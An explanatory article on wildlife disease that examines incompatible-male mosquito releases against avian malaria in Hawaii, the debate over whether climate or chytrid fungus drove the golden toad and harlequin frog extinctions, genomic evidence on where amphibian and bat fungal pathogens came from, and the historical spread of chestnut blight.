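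Seidl and colleagues inferred which birds mosquitoes preferred from how many birds of each species had malaria, rather than by identifying the blood inside wild mosquitoes. This would be misleading if species differed in how easily they become infected. They also assumed that wild birds infect mosquitoes in the same way as canaries. These assumptions matter more for ranking the species than for the main result, which is that nearly every mixture of birds they examined could sustain malaria. The total estimated infectiousness of the birds varied only from 0.27 to 0.37 across 11 sites, although the sites had very different species.

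Removing house finches would probably reduce transmission at some sites, but native birds would keep it going. Marm Kilpatrick, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Cruz (2026) that few, if any, warm lowland habitats with mosquitoes would be free of the parasite. Mosquitoes are a better target because every infection depends on them.

In the researchers' formula, the number of birds that catch malaria from one infected bird is proportional to the number of mosquitoes per bird. If each infected bird leads to nine more infections, mosquito numbers have to fall by more than eight-ninths, or about 89%, before malaria begins to die out. A smaller reduction would still save some birds because mosquitoes would bite them less often.

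### How incompatible males suppress mosquitoes

Spraying insecticide over a rainforest would also kill the native insects that many honeycreepers eat. The incompatible insect technique affects only one species of mosquito. It uses *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to young through the eggs.

Wild southern house mosquitoes in Hawaii already carry one strain of *Wolbachia*. For the releases, scientists used a line of the same species carrying a different strain, which originally came from the Asian tiger mosquito. The bacterium alters a male's sperm so that an egg develops normally only if it contains a matching strain.

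Workers rear the mosquitoes in a laboratory and remove the females, which are larger as pupae. Males feed on nectar and do not bite, so they cannot spread malaria.

**Outnumbering wild males.** Suppose a forest has 1,000 wild female mosquitoes and 1,000 wild males, and each female would leave five adult daughters if no males were released. If workers release 10,000 males that compete equally well for mates, only one wild female in 11 mates with a wild male, and the next generation has about 455 females. If they release only 2,000, a third of the females still breed successfully, and the population grows.

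A female that mates with a released male lays eggs that do not hatch. Females of this species usually mate only once, so she is unlikely to produce any young. The released males leave no descendants and do not pass on their strain of *Wolbachia*.

If workers release another 10,000 males in the second generation, the released males outnumber wild males by 22 to one, and the number of females falls to about 99. A third release reduces that number to about five. In practice the decline is slower because larvae survive better when fewer compete for food, and released males may be less successful at mating than wild ones.

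Mated females also fly in from outside the release area. If 20 arrived in each generation, they alone would leave 100 daughters, no matter how many males were released. Suppression therefore has to cover a large area and continue indefinitely, unless the mosquito is eliminated from the whole island.

Birds, Not Mosquitoes, a partnership of state and federal agencies and conservation groups, has been releasing these males on Maui since November 2023 and later extended the work to Kauai. Helicopters made the early deliveries to remote forest. Since 2025 drones have also dropped the mosquitoes in biodegradable pods, which spares crews some dangerous flying over steep, often cloudy mountains. The work is expensive because the males are short-lived and crews must keep replacing them. In 2023 the US Department of the Interior announced nearly $16 million for preventing extinctions of Hawaiian forest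 birds, which also covered captive breeding and other measures.

### The lawsuit and the risk of accidental females

The group Hawaiʻi Unites sued the state in 2023 over its approval of the Maui releases. It argued that the agencies should have prepared a full environmental impact statement instead of a shorter assessment. The releases still began that November.

One of the group's concerns is that some females may get through the sorting. These females can bite, and they can breed with the released males because both carry the same strain. Their daughters inherit it. While releases continue, most males in the forest are compatible with these females but not with wild ones, so the new line has a breeding advantage. If it replaced the wild population, the released males would no longer suppress the mosquitoes. Opponents also fear that females with the new strain might spread disease more easily.

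The agencies reply that sorting leaves very few females, that the mosquito species and *Wolbachia* are both already present in Hawaii, and that the mosquito is an introduced pest on which no native bird depends. Their argument about biting is persuasive. If one released mosquito in a million were female, a weekly release of 500,000 would add one female every two weeks to a forest that already has many. The risk that the new line establishes itself is more serious, because a few females could be enough to start it. Workers can test trapped females for the new strain, and if they find it spreading, they would have to stop the releases or change to another strain.

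### What a recovery would show

The number of male mosquitoes released measures effort and is weak evidence that birds are safer. If the releases work, more mosquito eggs should fail to hatch at first, then traps should catch fewer wild females, and later fewer birds should be infected.

Even if mosquito control works, the share of adult birds that are infected will fall slowly, because survivors stay infected for life. Seidl and colleagues use annual survival rates of 62% for adult ʻamakihi and 54% for adult ʻapapane. At those rates, about 38% of infected ʻamakihi and 29% of infected ʻapapane would still be alive two years after transmission stopped completely. Birds that hatched after the releases began are a better early test. If mosquito control is working, a smaller share of them should be infected than of young birds in similar forest without releases.

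A recovery after the releases would help separate the effect of mosquitoes from the effects of temperature and forest, which altitude comparisons cannot do, because the releases would change the mosquitoes but not the other two. The clearest result would be honeycreepers increasing and spreading downhill in valleys with releases but not in matched valleys without them. Rat control would have to be the same in both groups, since conservationists often trap rats where they are trying to save birds.

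Even then, pox would remain a possible explanation, because mosquitoes carry both pox and malaria. Researchers would need to test birds for each infection to find out which one had kept their numbers down. If the birds did not recover, the result would be harder to interpret. Mosquito numbers might not have fallen far enough, or a population as small as the kiwikiu's might keep shrinking for lack of mates. The ʻamakihi would also be a poor test species where it already tolerates malaria.

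## Climate or fungus: the golden toad and the harlequin frogs

In Hawaii, temperature limits where malaria can spread. Biologists have argued for more than thirty years over whether climate also helped a fungal disease kill off frogs in the mountains of Central and South America. The argument began with the golden toad, a small orange species from Monteverde, a protected cloud forest in Costa Rica.

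### What biologists counted at Monteverde

The golden toad lived only in stunted forest along the mountain ridge in and near the reserve. Pounds and Crump (1994), in *Amphibian Declines and Climate Disturbance*, report that more than 1,500 gathered at the main breeding site in April and May 1987. In 1988 only one came to that site, and a few others gathered four to five kilometres away. One toad appeared at the main site in 1989, the last year anyone saw the species. Intensive surveys from 1990 to 1992 found none.

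The harlequin frog *Atelopus varius* disappeared from the area at the same time. In March 1987, Pounds and Crump counted 403 along 200 metres of stream, the most they had ever seen there. In May 1988 the density was equivalent to five frogs per 200 metres, and by June there were none. Frogs of six other families also became scarce.

Sightings of both species fell by about 99% in a year. Far more than 1% of adult toads normally survive from one year to the next, so a failed breeding season cannot explain the collapse, and something must have killed the adults.

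Nobody could test the golden toads for Bd, because biologists did not identify the fungus until about a decade later. Bodies were also hard to find, since the toads spent about 95% of their time hidden in burrows and crevices. Karen Lips, who found dying frogs in Central America in 1996, recalls in *Witnessing extinction in real time* that biologists then "finally had bodies to examine". *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* (Crawford-Ash, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes an early debate over whether such losses were just natural fluctuations.

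### The drought of 1987

Pounds and Crump first looked at the weather in 1986–87, when there was an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. They compared 20 years of rain records from Monteverde, dividing each July-to-June year into four periods. Rainfall was abnormally low in all four periods only in 1986–87. Streams fed by groundwater fell to record lows in the first half of 1987, and temperatures were further above normal than at any other time on record.

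Researchers also saw 4.4 times as many harlequin frogs as they expected for the season, and for the first time females outnumbered males. Many females had hidden in damp crevices during an earlier drought. The likely explanation is that the crevices had dried out by March 1987 and the frogs had crowded into the last wet places by the stream.

Drought alone does not explain the deaths well. Harlequin frogs also vanished from the Caribbean side of the mountains, which stayed much wetter. Red-eyed leaf frogs survived the worst of the drought and came to their usual breeding sites when the rains returned in 1987, but then they disappeared too.

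Pounds and Crump therefore proposed that drought had combined with either pesticides concentrated in mist or an infection. They called the second idea the climate-linked epidemic hypothesis. Heat and thirst might have weakened the frogs' defences, and crowding would have helped an infection to spread. They thought it unlikely that a parasite would suddenly become so deadly without some such change. But that assumes the parasite was already there, and a newly arrived one can cause an epidemic without a change in the weather.

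### Less mist, warmer nights

Pounds and two colleagues extended the argument from one drought to long-term warming in *Biological response to climate change on a tropical mountain* (1999). Cloud forests depend on mist for moisture in the dry season. The researchers found that days without mist had become more common since the 1970s, and proposed that warming was raising the height at which clouds form. National Wildlife Federation's *Case of the Dwindling Cloud Forest* reports that one of them, the ornithologist Michael Fogden, had also noticed in his yearly bird counts that birds from lower slopes were moving uphill.

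In 2006, Pounds and his colleagues proposed in *Widespread amphibian extinctions from epidemic disease driven by global warming* that warming had increased cloud cover over tropical mountains. Clouds block sunlight by day and hold in heat at night, so days become cooler and nights warmer. Temperatures that used to swing above and below Bd's preferred range of 17 to 25 °C would stay within it for more hours, and the fungus would grow faster. "Disease is the bullet killing frogs, but climate change is pulling the trigger," Pounds said, as quoted by State of the Planet (2010), Columbia University's environmental news site.

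The evidence came from the harlequin frogs, genus *Atelopus*, which live from Costa Rica to the Andes and in parts of the lowlands. Rohr, Raffel and colleagues (2007), in *The role of climate, spatial structure, and geography in disease-related amphibian extinctions*, reported that 70 of 113 species were presumed extinct, most of them since 1980, though biologists have since found some of the missing species alive. Pounds and colleagues compared the year each species was last seen, taken from a database by 75 researchers, with tropical air temperatures and found that species tended to disappear just after warm years. The correlation with the previous year's temperature was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 80% of the missing species were last seen after a relatively warm year, a figure that *Path for recovery*, a 2024 study of an Ecuadorian harlequin toad, still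 cites.

### A wave of infection

In *Riding the Wave*, Lips, Diffendorfer and colleagues (2008) argued that the same losses looked like the spread of a newly introduced disease. They estimated when each population had actually collapsed, took the earliest collapse in each region as the starting point, and tested whether later collapses were further from it. They assumed that Bd spread along mountain chains, because the lowlands are too warm for it.

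| Route | Average spread per year | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica and Panama | 21 km | 97% |
| Ecuador north into Colombia | 43 km | 47% |
| Ecuador northeast towards Venezuela | 57 km | 40% |
| Ecuador south into Peru | 62 km | 49% |

A fifth route, west from Caracas, showed a significant pattern only when the researchers left out one species. The South American waves are also less convincing than the Central American one because the researchers chose the starting points and routes after seeing the dates. Having several of each to choose from makes it easier to find an apparent wave.

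In Central America, the wave also explains why related toads were still thriving at Las Tablas, farther southeast in Costa Rica. This had puzzled Pounds and Crump, who suggested that local topography had protected the toads from the bad weather. *Spread of Amphibian Chytrid Fungus across Lowland Populations of Túngara Frogs* lists Las Tablas among the places where amphibians declined between 1993 and 1997, so the fungus had probably not arrived when Pounds and Crump noted this.

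If Bd was new, frogs collected earlier should not carry it. Lips and colleagues examined skin from 64 frogs of 18 species collected at Monteverde between 1979 and 1984, and found no Bd. This result puts an upper limit of 5.6% on the proportion of frogs infected, which they misread as the probability that the fungus had been present but undetected. The fungus could have been present but rare, or could have arrived in 1985.

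A later museum study narrowed that gap. Cheng, Rovito and colleagues (2011), in *Coincident mass extirpation of neotropical amphibians*, tested preserved amphibians from southern Mexico, Guatemala and Monteverde for Bd DNA. At each place they found no Bd in several years of specimens, then found it in various species during the decline. The dates suggest that Bd spread south from Mexico in the early 1970s and reached Monteverde by 1987. This is by far the best evidence that the golden toad disappeared during an outbreak of Bd.

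### The same dates, read two ways

Both sides used the harlequin frog database but disagreed about what a last sighting means. Pounds and colleagues took it as a rough date for the species' disappearance. Lips and colleagues pointed out that it might only record the last time a biologist visited. A last sighting can also come long after a collapse. *Atelopus bomolochos* of Ecuador crashed in 1980, but someone saw a single animal in 2002, and the 2006 analysis classed the species as stable.

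For about half of the 54 species checked, the last sighting and the estimated decline fell in different years. The average gap between the two dates was 11 years. Errors of that size seriously weaken a claim about what happened one year after a warm year, though they matter little when tracing a wave that takes decades to cross a continent.

Lips and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the dates 10,000 times. With errors of typically two years, only 1.4% of the trials gave a correlation as strong as the original. With errors of six years, the average correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The Central American wave remained statistically significant with errors of up to 16 years.

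This test is less damaging than it looks, because random error nearly always weakens a correlation. The original dates already contained errors, and adding more cannot show how strong the correlation would be with the true dates. The better objection is that a real one-year effect should hardly have been visible in such poor data, so the correlation of 0.65 probably came from something else.

Pounds and colleagues argued that errors could produce their result only if last sightings tended to follow warm years for some other reason. The Monteverde counts suggest a possible reason, because harlequin frogs were easiest to see in the hot, dry March of 1987, when they had left their crevices. If other species behave the same way, biologists would record more last sightings around El Niño years even if the frogs died later. It is unknown whether this happened across the genus.

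The two sides also disagreed about how losses varied with altitude. Pounds and colleagues reported that losses peaked between about 1,000 and 2,400 metres, where they expected warming to help Bd most. They had counted a species as missing only if nobody had seen it after 1998. When Lips and colleagues used each species' recorded status instead, the peak disappeared. Every species above 1,000 metres had declined, against 30% of those near sea level. The fungus does well in cool mountains, so warming isn't needed to explain this pattern.

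### Two trends that rise together

Rohr, Raffel and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the links between climate, disease spread, and amphibian declines*, tested both accounts. They confirmed that extinctions and air temperature were correlated over several decades, but regional banana and beer production predicted the extinctions better than temperature did. These correlations need not be causal, because production, temperature and the number of lost species all rose through the 1980s and 1990s, and any two things that rise over the same years will be correlated.

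Rohr and colleagues also tested the proposed climate mechanism directly, by checking whether extinctions followed increases in cloud cover, a narrowing gap between day and night temperatures, or faster predicted growth of Bd. Almost all the results were the opposite of what the climate hypothesis predicted. They found somewhat more support for the idea that the fungus had spread in a wave. Losses were clustered in space and time even when they assumed nothing about where the fungus had started, but they could not tell what had caused the clustering.

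Researchers usually deal with shared trends by fitting a smooth trend to each series, subtracting it, and checking whether the remaining ups and downs match. Rohr and Raffel (2010), in *Linking global climate and temperature variability to widespread amphibian declines*, did this for the harlequin frogs. The trend, which they interpreted as the spread of Bd, accounted for 59% of the variation in losses over time. El Niño accounted for 59% of what remained, or 24% of the total.

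Of the 26 climate variables they tested, only those related to temperature variability could explain the pattern. They proposed that the fungus adapts to sudden temperature changes faster than the frogs' defences do. In Scientific American's *Is the Frog-Killing Chytrid Fungus Fueled by Climate Fluctuations?*, Rohr suggested that the skin secretions frogs use against fungi may be sensitive to temperature. He expected climate to explain much less of the variation than epidemic spread.

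This is a much better climate argument than the one from average warming, but it has weaknesses. With 26 variables, one or two would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. The 59% attributed to the fungus could include anything else that changed steadily, such as habitat loss. The analysis also relied on last-seen dates, so it may have the same bias towards sightings in El Niño years.

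Experiments partly support this mechanism. *Higher temperature variability increases the impact of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* reports that effect in tadpoles kept in artificial ponds. In *Shifts in temperature influence how Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infects amphibian larvae*, however, the effect depended on the direction of the change. Tadpoles moved from 15 to 20 °C had more Bd than those kept at 20 °C throughout, while those moved from 20 to 15 °C had less than those kept at 15 °C. Earlier studies of adult frogs found a different pattern. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show that variable weather generally makes Bd worse, and both experiments used tadpoles, which seldom die of it.

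### A century of weather in tree trunks

Monteverde's weather records covered only a few decades, too short to show how unusual 1987 was. The climate scientists Kevin Anchukaitis and Michael Evans extended them using trees. Many tropical trees grow all year and form no clear rings, but the water they take up in the dry season contains more oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen. Oxygen-18 levels in the wood can therefore be used to identify past wet and dry seasons.

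Anchukaitis, Evans and Wheelwright (2008) had already checked the method at Monteverde, where the yearly growth they inferred from the oxygen cycles matched direct measurements of trunk growth. For the longer record, according to State of the Planet, Anchukaitis sampled nearly 30 trees to find suitable ones, and the two researchers analysed thousands of slivers of wood.

Their 2010 results covered about a century and showed that dry-season moisture varied mainly with El Niño. They found no drying trend that they could link to global warming. The golden toad vanished during an exceptionally dry spell caused by the 1986–87 El Niño, which Anchukaitis said triggered the extinction.

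The first part of that conclusion is sound, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Tree trunks can show that a drought coincided with the toad's disappearance, but not that the drought made an infection worse. Wood oxygen also records moisture, so it is poor evidence about warmer nights. *Experimental evidence of climate change extinction risk in Neotropical montane epiphytes*, a 2024 study of plants that grow on trees, states that longer droughts and warmer nights have continued at Monteverde since Pounds's team reported them in 1999. Both findings could be right if a dry season's total moisture stays about the same while the rain and mist arrive on fewer days.

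### Which explanations remain open

Climate alone is the weakest explanation. It does not account for the losses on Monteverde's wetter slope, or for the frogs that died elsewhere in good weather as Bd arrived. The idea that average warming brought mountain habitats into Bd's preferred temperature range is also poorly supported. The main correlation behind it had a simpler explanation, and its predictions mostly failed.

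Bd alone could have caused the losses at Monteverde. It eliminated frogs at El Copé and in the Sierra Nevada, where no drought is known to have been needed, and museum specimens show that it was present at Monteverde when the declines occurred. A drought may still have changed the speed or severity of the outbreak there. Crowding along streams during a drought would have helped the fungus spread between harlequin frogs, but the drought would also have harmed Bd away from water, because the fungus dies if it dries out. Golden toads did not gather by streams, so the crowding argument is weaker for them.

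Later attempts to link particular declines to weather have the same difficulty. *Path for recovery* examines the Jambato toad of Ecuador, which was counted at up to 50 per square metre at one site in 1981 but crashed in the late 1980s. It concludes that Bd and climate probably acted together, and notes that 1979 had been the driest year and 1983 the hottest. But those extremes came several years before the crash, and most declines will have some extreme year in the decade before them. Lips and colleagues found no Bd in 89 museum specimens of this toad collected between 1953 and November 1987, which again suggests that the fungus was new.

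Bd was most likely the main cause of the golden toad's extinction, and the drought at most a contributing one. Biologists don't know whether the toad would have survived the same epidemic in a wet year, and they may never know, because they have no bodies and only one drought to study. For the harlequin frogs as a group, however, if biologists can use preserved specimens to date the arrival of Bd at many sites, they can compare losses where it arrived during an El Niño with losses where it arrived in ordinary years, without relying on last-seen dates.

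## Genetic evidence on where the pathogens came from

Preserved frogs can show when Bd reached a forest, but not where it came from. To find that out, biologists compare the DNA of the fungus from different parts of the world. The origin matters because a newly arrived fungus could cause an epidemic by itself, whereas one that had lived among the frogs for centuries would probably have needed some other change to become so deadly.

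### How DNA shows ancestry

When a fungus reproduces, small errors in copying its DNA create mutations that its descendants inherit. Two fungi that share many of these mutations probably share a recent ancestor. Biologists usually culture the fungus from one infected animal and sequence the genome of that culture, called an isolate. They then build a family tree by grouping the isolates that share the most mutations, and they call its major branches lineages.

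A pathogen is usually most genetically varied where it has lived longest. If a fungus exists in 100 slightly different forms in its native range and a shipment of frogs carries two of them overseas, the whole population abroad descends from those two. High diversity can be misleading, because it can also arise where fungi have arrived from several sources, and researchers may not have sampled the true source.

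The first genetic studies of the amphibian chytrid fungus compared a few stretches of DNA and found almost no variation among isolates from Africa, Australia, Panama and North America. As *Early-diverging fungal phyla* notes, this suggested a clone that had spread recently, but did not show where it came from. In *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus*, Weldon, du Preez and colleagues (2004) proposed southern Africa after finding signs of the fungus in the skin of archived frogs. Other researchers favoured North America, South America or Japan.

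### The case for East Asia

In *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (2018), O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues compared the whole genomes of 234 Bd isolates from every continent where the fungus occurs, including 177 they had sequenced themselves. They found that a short stretch of DNA used in many earlier studies does not reliably separate the lineages, which probably explains much of the disagreement about Bd's origin.

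Their tree had four main lineages. *Hybridization Facilitates Adaptive Evolution in Two Major Fungal Pathogens* describes another, BdASIA-3, which Byrne and colleagues identified from skin swabs and reported in 2019. Swabs let researchers study the fungus in places where nobody has managed to culture it.

| Lineage | Where researchers have mainly found it |
|---|---|
| BdGPL, the "Global Panzootic Lineage" | Worldwide, and in most recorded declines |
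| BdCAPE | Southern and western Africa |
| BdASIA-1 | Korea |
| BdASIA-2/BdBRAZIL | Brazil, and introduced bullfrogs in Korea |
| BdASIA-3 | Southeast Asia |

Of the Bd lineages, BdASIA-1 looked most like the ancestral population. On average, two of its isolates differed at three times as many places in the genome as two isolates from any other lineage. It also shared more of its variation with the rest of the world's Bd than any other lineage did. The other lineages showed genetic signs of past fluctuations in population size or strong natural selection, which are expected when a fungus invades new regions and hosts, but BdASIA-1 seemed to have been stable for a long time.

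O'Hanlon and colleagues had only eight isolates of BdASIA-1, seven from wild Korean frogs and one from the Belgian pet trade. These isolates show unusual diversity in Korea, but they cannot rule out an even more diverse population elsewhere in Asia. None of the eight came from a visibly sick animal. *Is Chytridiomycosis an Emerging Infectious Disease in Asia?*, an earlier survey of 3,363 amphibians, found Bd in only 2.2%, and biologists had not linked any decline in Asia to it. Both results fit a long shared history between the fungus and its Asian hosts.

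### How a dated family tree is made

An isolate collected in 2016 has had 18 more years to gain mutations than one collected in 1998. Researchers can plot the number of mutations separating each isolate from the base of the tree against the year it was collected. The slope gives the mutation rate, and extending the line back to zero mutations gives a rough date for the common ancestor. For a more careful estimate, researchers use computer models to test many possible trees and rates.

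O'Hanlon and colleagues had 184 isolates with known collection dates from those 18 years. They analysed Bd's mitochondrial DNA (a small, separate set of about 178,000 DNA letters) and part of its main, nuclear genome. Only BdGPL showed a clear increase in mutations over time, so it was the only lineage they could date this way.

The estimated mitochondrial rate was about one mutation per million DNA letters a year, or 0.18 a year across the whole mitochondrial genome, which is one every five or six years. Over 18 years, a line of descent would gain only about three mutations, so one more or one fewer by chance changes the slope of the fitted line a lot. The 95% interval for the rate runs from one mutation every 3.5 years to one every 13, and the uncertainty grows when researchers extend the line back beyond the years they sampled.

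| Method | Central date for BdGPL's common ancestor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DNA | 1898 | 1809–1941 |
| Mitochondrial DNA | 1962 | 1859–1988 |
| Mitochondrial DNA plus dates of early detections | 1975 | 1939–1989 |

The central date of 1975 must be too late, because the researchers used a 1972 detection from Central America, and an ancestor cannot be younger than its descendants. An earlier date within that interval is possible.

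O'Hanlon and colleagues link the spread of BdGPL to the growth of the amphibian trade in the twentieth century. The dates are consistent with this, but the intervals are wide enough to fit many other explanations. The researchers point out that the intervals also cover the great expansion of world trade that began in the 1820s. The common ancestor may also have lived in Asia for decades before any of its descendants left.

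Evidence from traded animals is more direct. Traded amphibians carried every lineage of the chytrid fungus, and in ten cases the fungus was not native to the region.

Earlier estimates for the same ancestor ranged from 100 to 26,000 years ago. The 26,000-year estimate used a mutation rate more than 300 times slower than the rates O'Hanlon and colleagues measured. Recombination, in which fungi exchange pieces of DNA, also distorts dates. A piece from a distant relative can bring in dozens of differences at once, and a model that treats each as a separate mutation will overestimate the tree's age.

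In *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage* (2024), Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues dated the BdCAPE lineage in Africa using 30 isolates and two preserved toads. They first removed suspected recombined pieces of sequence, which reduced the number of variable sites from 674 to 195. They then estimated that the common ancestor lived 26 years before 2017, with an interval of 14 to 67 years.

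However, their mitochondrial mutation rate for BdCAPE was about 20 times the rate for BdGPL, although they call it only marginally faster. At the slower rate, the BdCAPE ancestor would be roughly 500 years old instead of 26. Lineages can evolve at different speeds, but a twentyfold difference within one species suggests that at least one of the rates is wrong.

### Brazil and the bullfrog trade

O'Hanlon and colleagues could not tell whether BdASIA-2/BdBRAZIL had travelled from Asia to Brazil or from Brazil to Asia. The likely carrier was the North American bullfrog, which people farm for its legs. Bullfrogs can carry heavy infections without falling ill. In *Bullfrog farms release virulent zoospores of the frog-killing fungus*, Ribeiro, Carvalho and colleagues identify Brazilian farms as a source of Bd in the surrounding environment.

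Ribeiro, Ernetti and colleagues (2025), in *Origin and global spread of an endemic chytrid fungus lineage*, argue that one lineage of chytrid fungus began in Brazil, where it is common in both wild frogs and farmed bullfrogs. Julião (2026), in *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil*, reports that an earlier museum study had found the lineage in a Brazilian frog from 1916, before bullfrogs first reached the country in 1935. Ribeiro, Ernetti and colleagues also examined 3,617 international trade routes for frog meat. The United States imported frog meat from Brazil from 1991 to 2009, and South Korea imported it from the United States in 2004 and 2008. They found no recorded exports from South Korea to the other countries where the lineage occurs.

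The 1916 frog is good evidence that bullfrogs did not bring the lineage to Brazil. The lineage could still have arrived earlier by some other route, and trade records are unlikely to include every frog that was transported. Julião writes that the study "confirms" a Brazilian origin, but Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that their findings are consistent with one and call for more detailed genomic work. In The Wildlife Society's *Lethal frog fungus has origins in Brazil*, Bruce Waldman, who worked on the 2018 study but not on the new one, called the evidence strong.

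A Brazilian origin for this lineage would not overturn an Asian origin for BdGPL, which biologists blame for most of the declines.

### New arrival or old resident

The novel-pathogen and endemic-pathogen hypotheses differ on whether Bd was new to the places where frogs died or already there. Museum specimens seem at first to support the endemic-pathogen hypothesis, because some infected ones are much older than the mass declines. The oldest known infected specimen comes from Bolivia and dates from 1863, according to The Wildlife Society. *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* lists infected specimens from the United States in 1888, Brazil in 1894 and Asia in 1902.

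But most of these tests show only that some lineage of Bd was present. Ribeiro and colleagues tested 2,280 museum specimens and found Bd in 40, but the DNA was often too poor to identify the lineage. A frog infected in 1888 might have carried a mild local lineage, and BdGPL could still have arrived a century later. Karen Lips, who recorded the outbreak at El Copé, told The Scientist in *Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found* that Bd is "a whole portfolio of pathogens". Both hypotheses can therefore be right about the same country if each describes a different lineage.

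*Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic* (Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) tests the two hypotheses at a single site, the Boracéia Biological Station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest. Frogs declined sharply there between 1979 and 1982, and several species disappeared. The researchers swabbed 327 preserved frogs and tested the swabs for Bd DNA.

| When collected | Frogs tested | Frogs with Bd |
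|---|---|---|
| Before 1979 | 230 | 0 |
| 1983–1988 | 97 | 57 |

In the 1983 frogs, every identifiable fungus was BdGPL. The supposedly native BdBRAZIL first appeared in 1984 and was the most common lineage by 1988. It may have lived elsewhere in the Atlantic Forest for a century, but at Boracéia it was either absent or rare before the declines. These results strongly favour a new arrival at this site, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the forest.

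### False negatives in preserved skins

A negative result from an old frog may only mean that the fungal DNA has decayed. Museums often fix specimens in formalin, which damages DNA, and store them in alcohol for decades. If 5% of the 230 early frogs had carried Bd, a perfect test would almost certainly have found at least one infection. A test that detected only one infection in five would have had about a 10% chance of finding none.

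Boyette and colleagues therefore measured how fragmented the DNA was. Their test needs an unbroken piece about 146 letters long, and the average fragment in frogs from the 1970s was 232 letters. Some fragments would have been too short, and samples with longer fragments tested positive more often. But a test that found Bd in 59% of the later frogs is unlikely to have missed a similar epidemic in frogs collected only a few years earlier.

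Pathologists also examined skin from 55 of the frogs under a microscope, without knowing the DNA results. They saw no Bd in any of the 25 frogs that had tested negative, 21 of which dated from before the decline. This check is weaker for light infections, because they saw the fungus in only 8 of the 15 frogs with little Bd DNA.

Frogs stored in the same jar can contaminate each other with loose skin and spores, so one infected animal may cause false positives in its neighbours. Boyette and colleagues rinsed each frog before swabbing it and also tested 33 samples from the jars, finding no detectable Bd in those samples. An isolated old positive is less reliable if nobody tested the jar.

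### The origins of Bsal and the bat fungus

O'Hanlon and colleagues also give Asia as the origin of Bsal and link its appearance in Europe to the pet trade. Much of the evidence for an Asian origin comes from Asian newts, which carried Bsal long before the Dutch outbreak and can sometimes survive it. The genetic evidence is less complete than it is for Bd. The Japanese survey that found no apparent deaths from Bsal also found little variation in the fungus, so it did not reveal a centre of diversity like the one for Bd in Korea. Bsal may have come from another part of Asia.

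The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome is much more varied in Europe than in North America, where isolates are almost identical. We would expect this if all the American fungi descend from very few spores that crossed the Atlantic. In 2025 researchers reported that the fungus is two species, each specialised on different bats. They traced the American outbreak to a population of one of these species in Ukraine. If the other species also reached North America, it might harm bats that the first has largely spared.

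### What an arrival date leaves open

The date intervals for BdGPL are far too wide to test whether the fungus wiped out a particular species. The golden toad was last seen in 1989, which is compatible with an ancestor that lived at any time between 1809 and 1988. Even an exact date would show only when the lineage began to diversify, not when it reached Monteverde.

Museum frogs can narrow the date when the chytrid fungus Bd arrived at one site, but linking its arrival to the frog deaths is harder. Nobody collected frogs at Boracéia between 1978 and 1982, so there are no specimens from the decline itself. All 57 infected frogs came from species that had stayed common or whose history was unclear. Three species had clearly declined but could still be found, and none of the 15 frogs tested from them carried Bd.

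Boyette and colleagues suggest that these three species encountered the fungus less often because they breed on land, while the more exposed stream-breeding frogs had already vanished. This is plausible and fits the pattern at El Copé, but infected frogs from the missing species would be much better evidence. The researchers also accept that climate may have affected the outbreak, but reject a recent argument that it explains the Brazilian declines better than Bd does.

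In an experiment by O'Hanlon and colleagues, BdGPL killed significantly more young common toads than the three other types of Bd tested. But in the team's worldwide collection, BdCAPE isolates were about as likely as BdGPL isolates to come from diseased animals. Identifying the lineage therefore helps to estimate the danger to a frog population, but the outcome also depends on the species and its living conditions.

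## Chestnut blight in forest records and breeding trials

Foresters watched chestnut blight spread from tree to tree, whereas nobody collected frogs at Boracéia while they were disappearing. The blight's role in the chestnut's collapse is not in serious doubt. The number of trees before it arrived is much less certain, and breeders disagree about how to bring the species back.

### From the Bronx to Mississippi

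In 1904 Hermann Merkel, a forester at the Bronx Zoo in New York, noticed that its chestnuts were dying. *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration* (Westbrook, Malukiewicz and colleagues, 2026) states that the fungus came in on Asian chestnuts in the late 1800s, so it had probably been spreading for years before he saw it. Pennsylvania set up a commission in 1911 to stop the disease by felling infected trees, and gave up about two years later. Blight reached the southern Appalachians in the 1920s. By 1950 it had killed chestnuts from Maine to Mississippi, some 1,400 kilometres from New York, an average advance of about 30 kilometres a year.

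Under the bark, the fungus kills living cells with oxalic acid and then feeds on the dead tissue. As the canker widens around the stem, it destroys the inner bark, which carries sugar down from the leaves, and the thin layer of cells that makes new bark and wood.

The fungus does badly below ground, probably because soil microbes suppress it. The root collar, where the trunk meets the roots, therefore stays alive and sends up new shoots. Young shoots have smooth bark with few openings, but as a shoot thickens, its bark cracks, the fungus gets in and the shoot dies. The roots can keep resprouting for decades, but each lost shoot uses up stored food, and taller trees shade the next one.

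The fungus also lives on dead chestnut wood and on oaks, which it seldom kills, so the disease has persisted even as chestnuts have become scarce. Westbrook and colleagues describe it as present throughout the chestnut's former range.

Ink disease, an introduced disease that was already killing southern chestnuts in the 1800s, attacks the roots, so the tree cannot resprout. It occurs mainly in warm, poorly drained soils in the southeast, but researchers expect it to move north as winters warm. It could then kill many of the root systems that have survived blight.

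### Four billion trees

The US Forest Service and the American Chestnut Foundation, the charity that runs the largest breeding programme, both estimate that about four billion trees died. The Foundation gives its figure on the web page *Darling 58 /54*. The State University of New York College of Environmental Science and Forestry (SUNY ESF) writes "over 3 billion" in its petition to release an engineered chestnut. Westbrook and colleagues, many of whom work for the Foundation, write only "billions".

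Nobody counted the chestnuts across their whole range before they died. Congress did not authorise a national forest survey until 1928, when blight had already spread through much of the range. Any total has to come from multiplying an area by an assumed density. The range covered roughly 80 million hectares, though much of that was farmland by 1900. An average of 50 chestnuts per hectare would give four billion trees, and 30 would give 2.4 billion. The total also depends on whether saplings count and whether several stems growing from one old stump are one tree or several.

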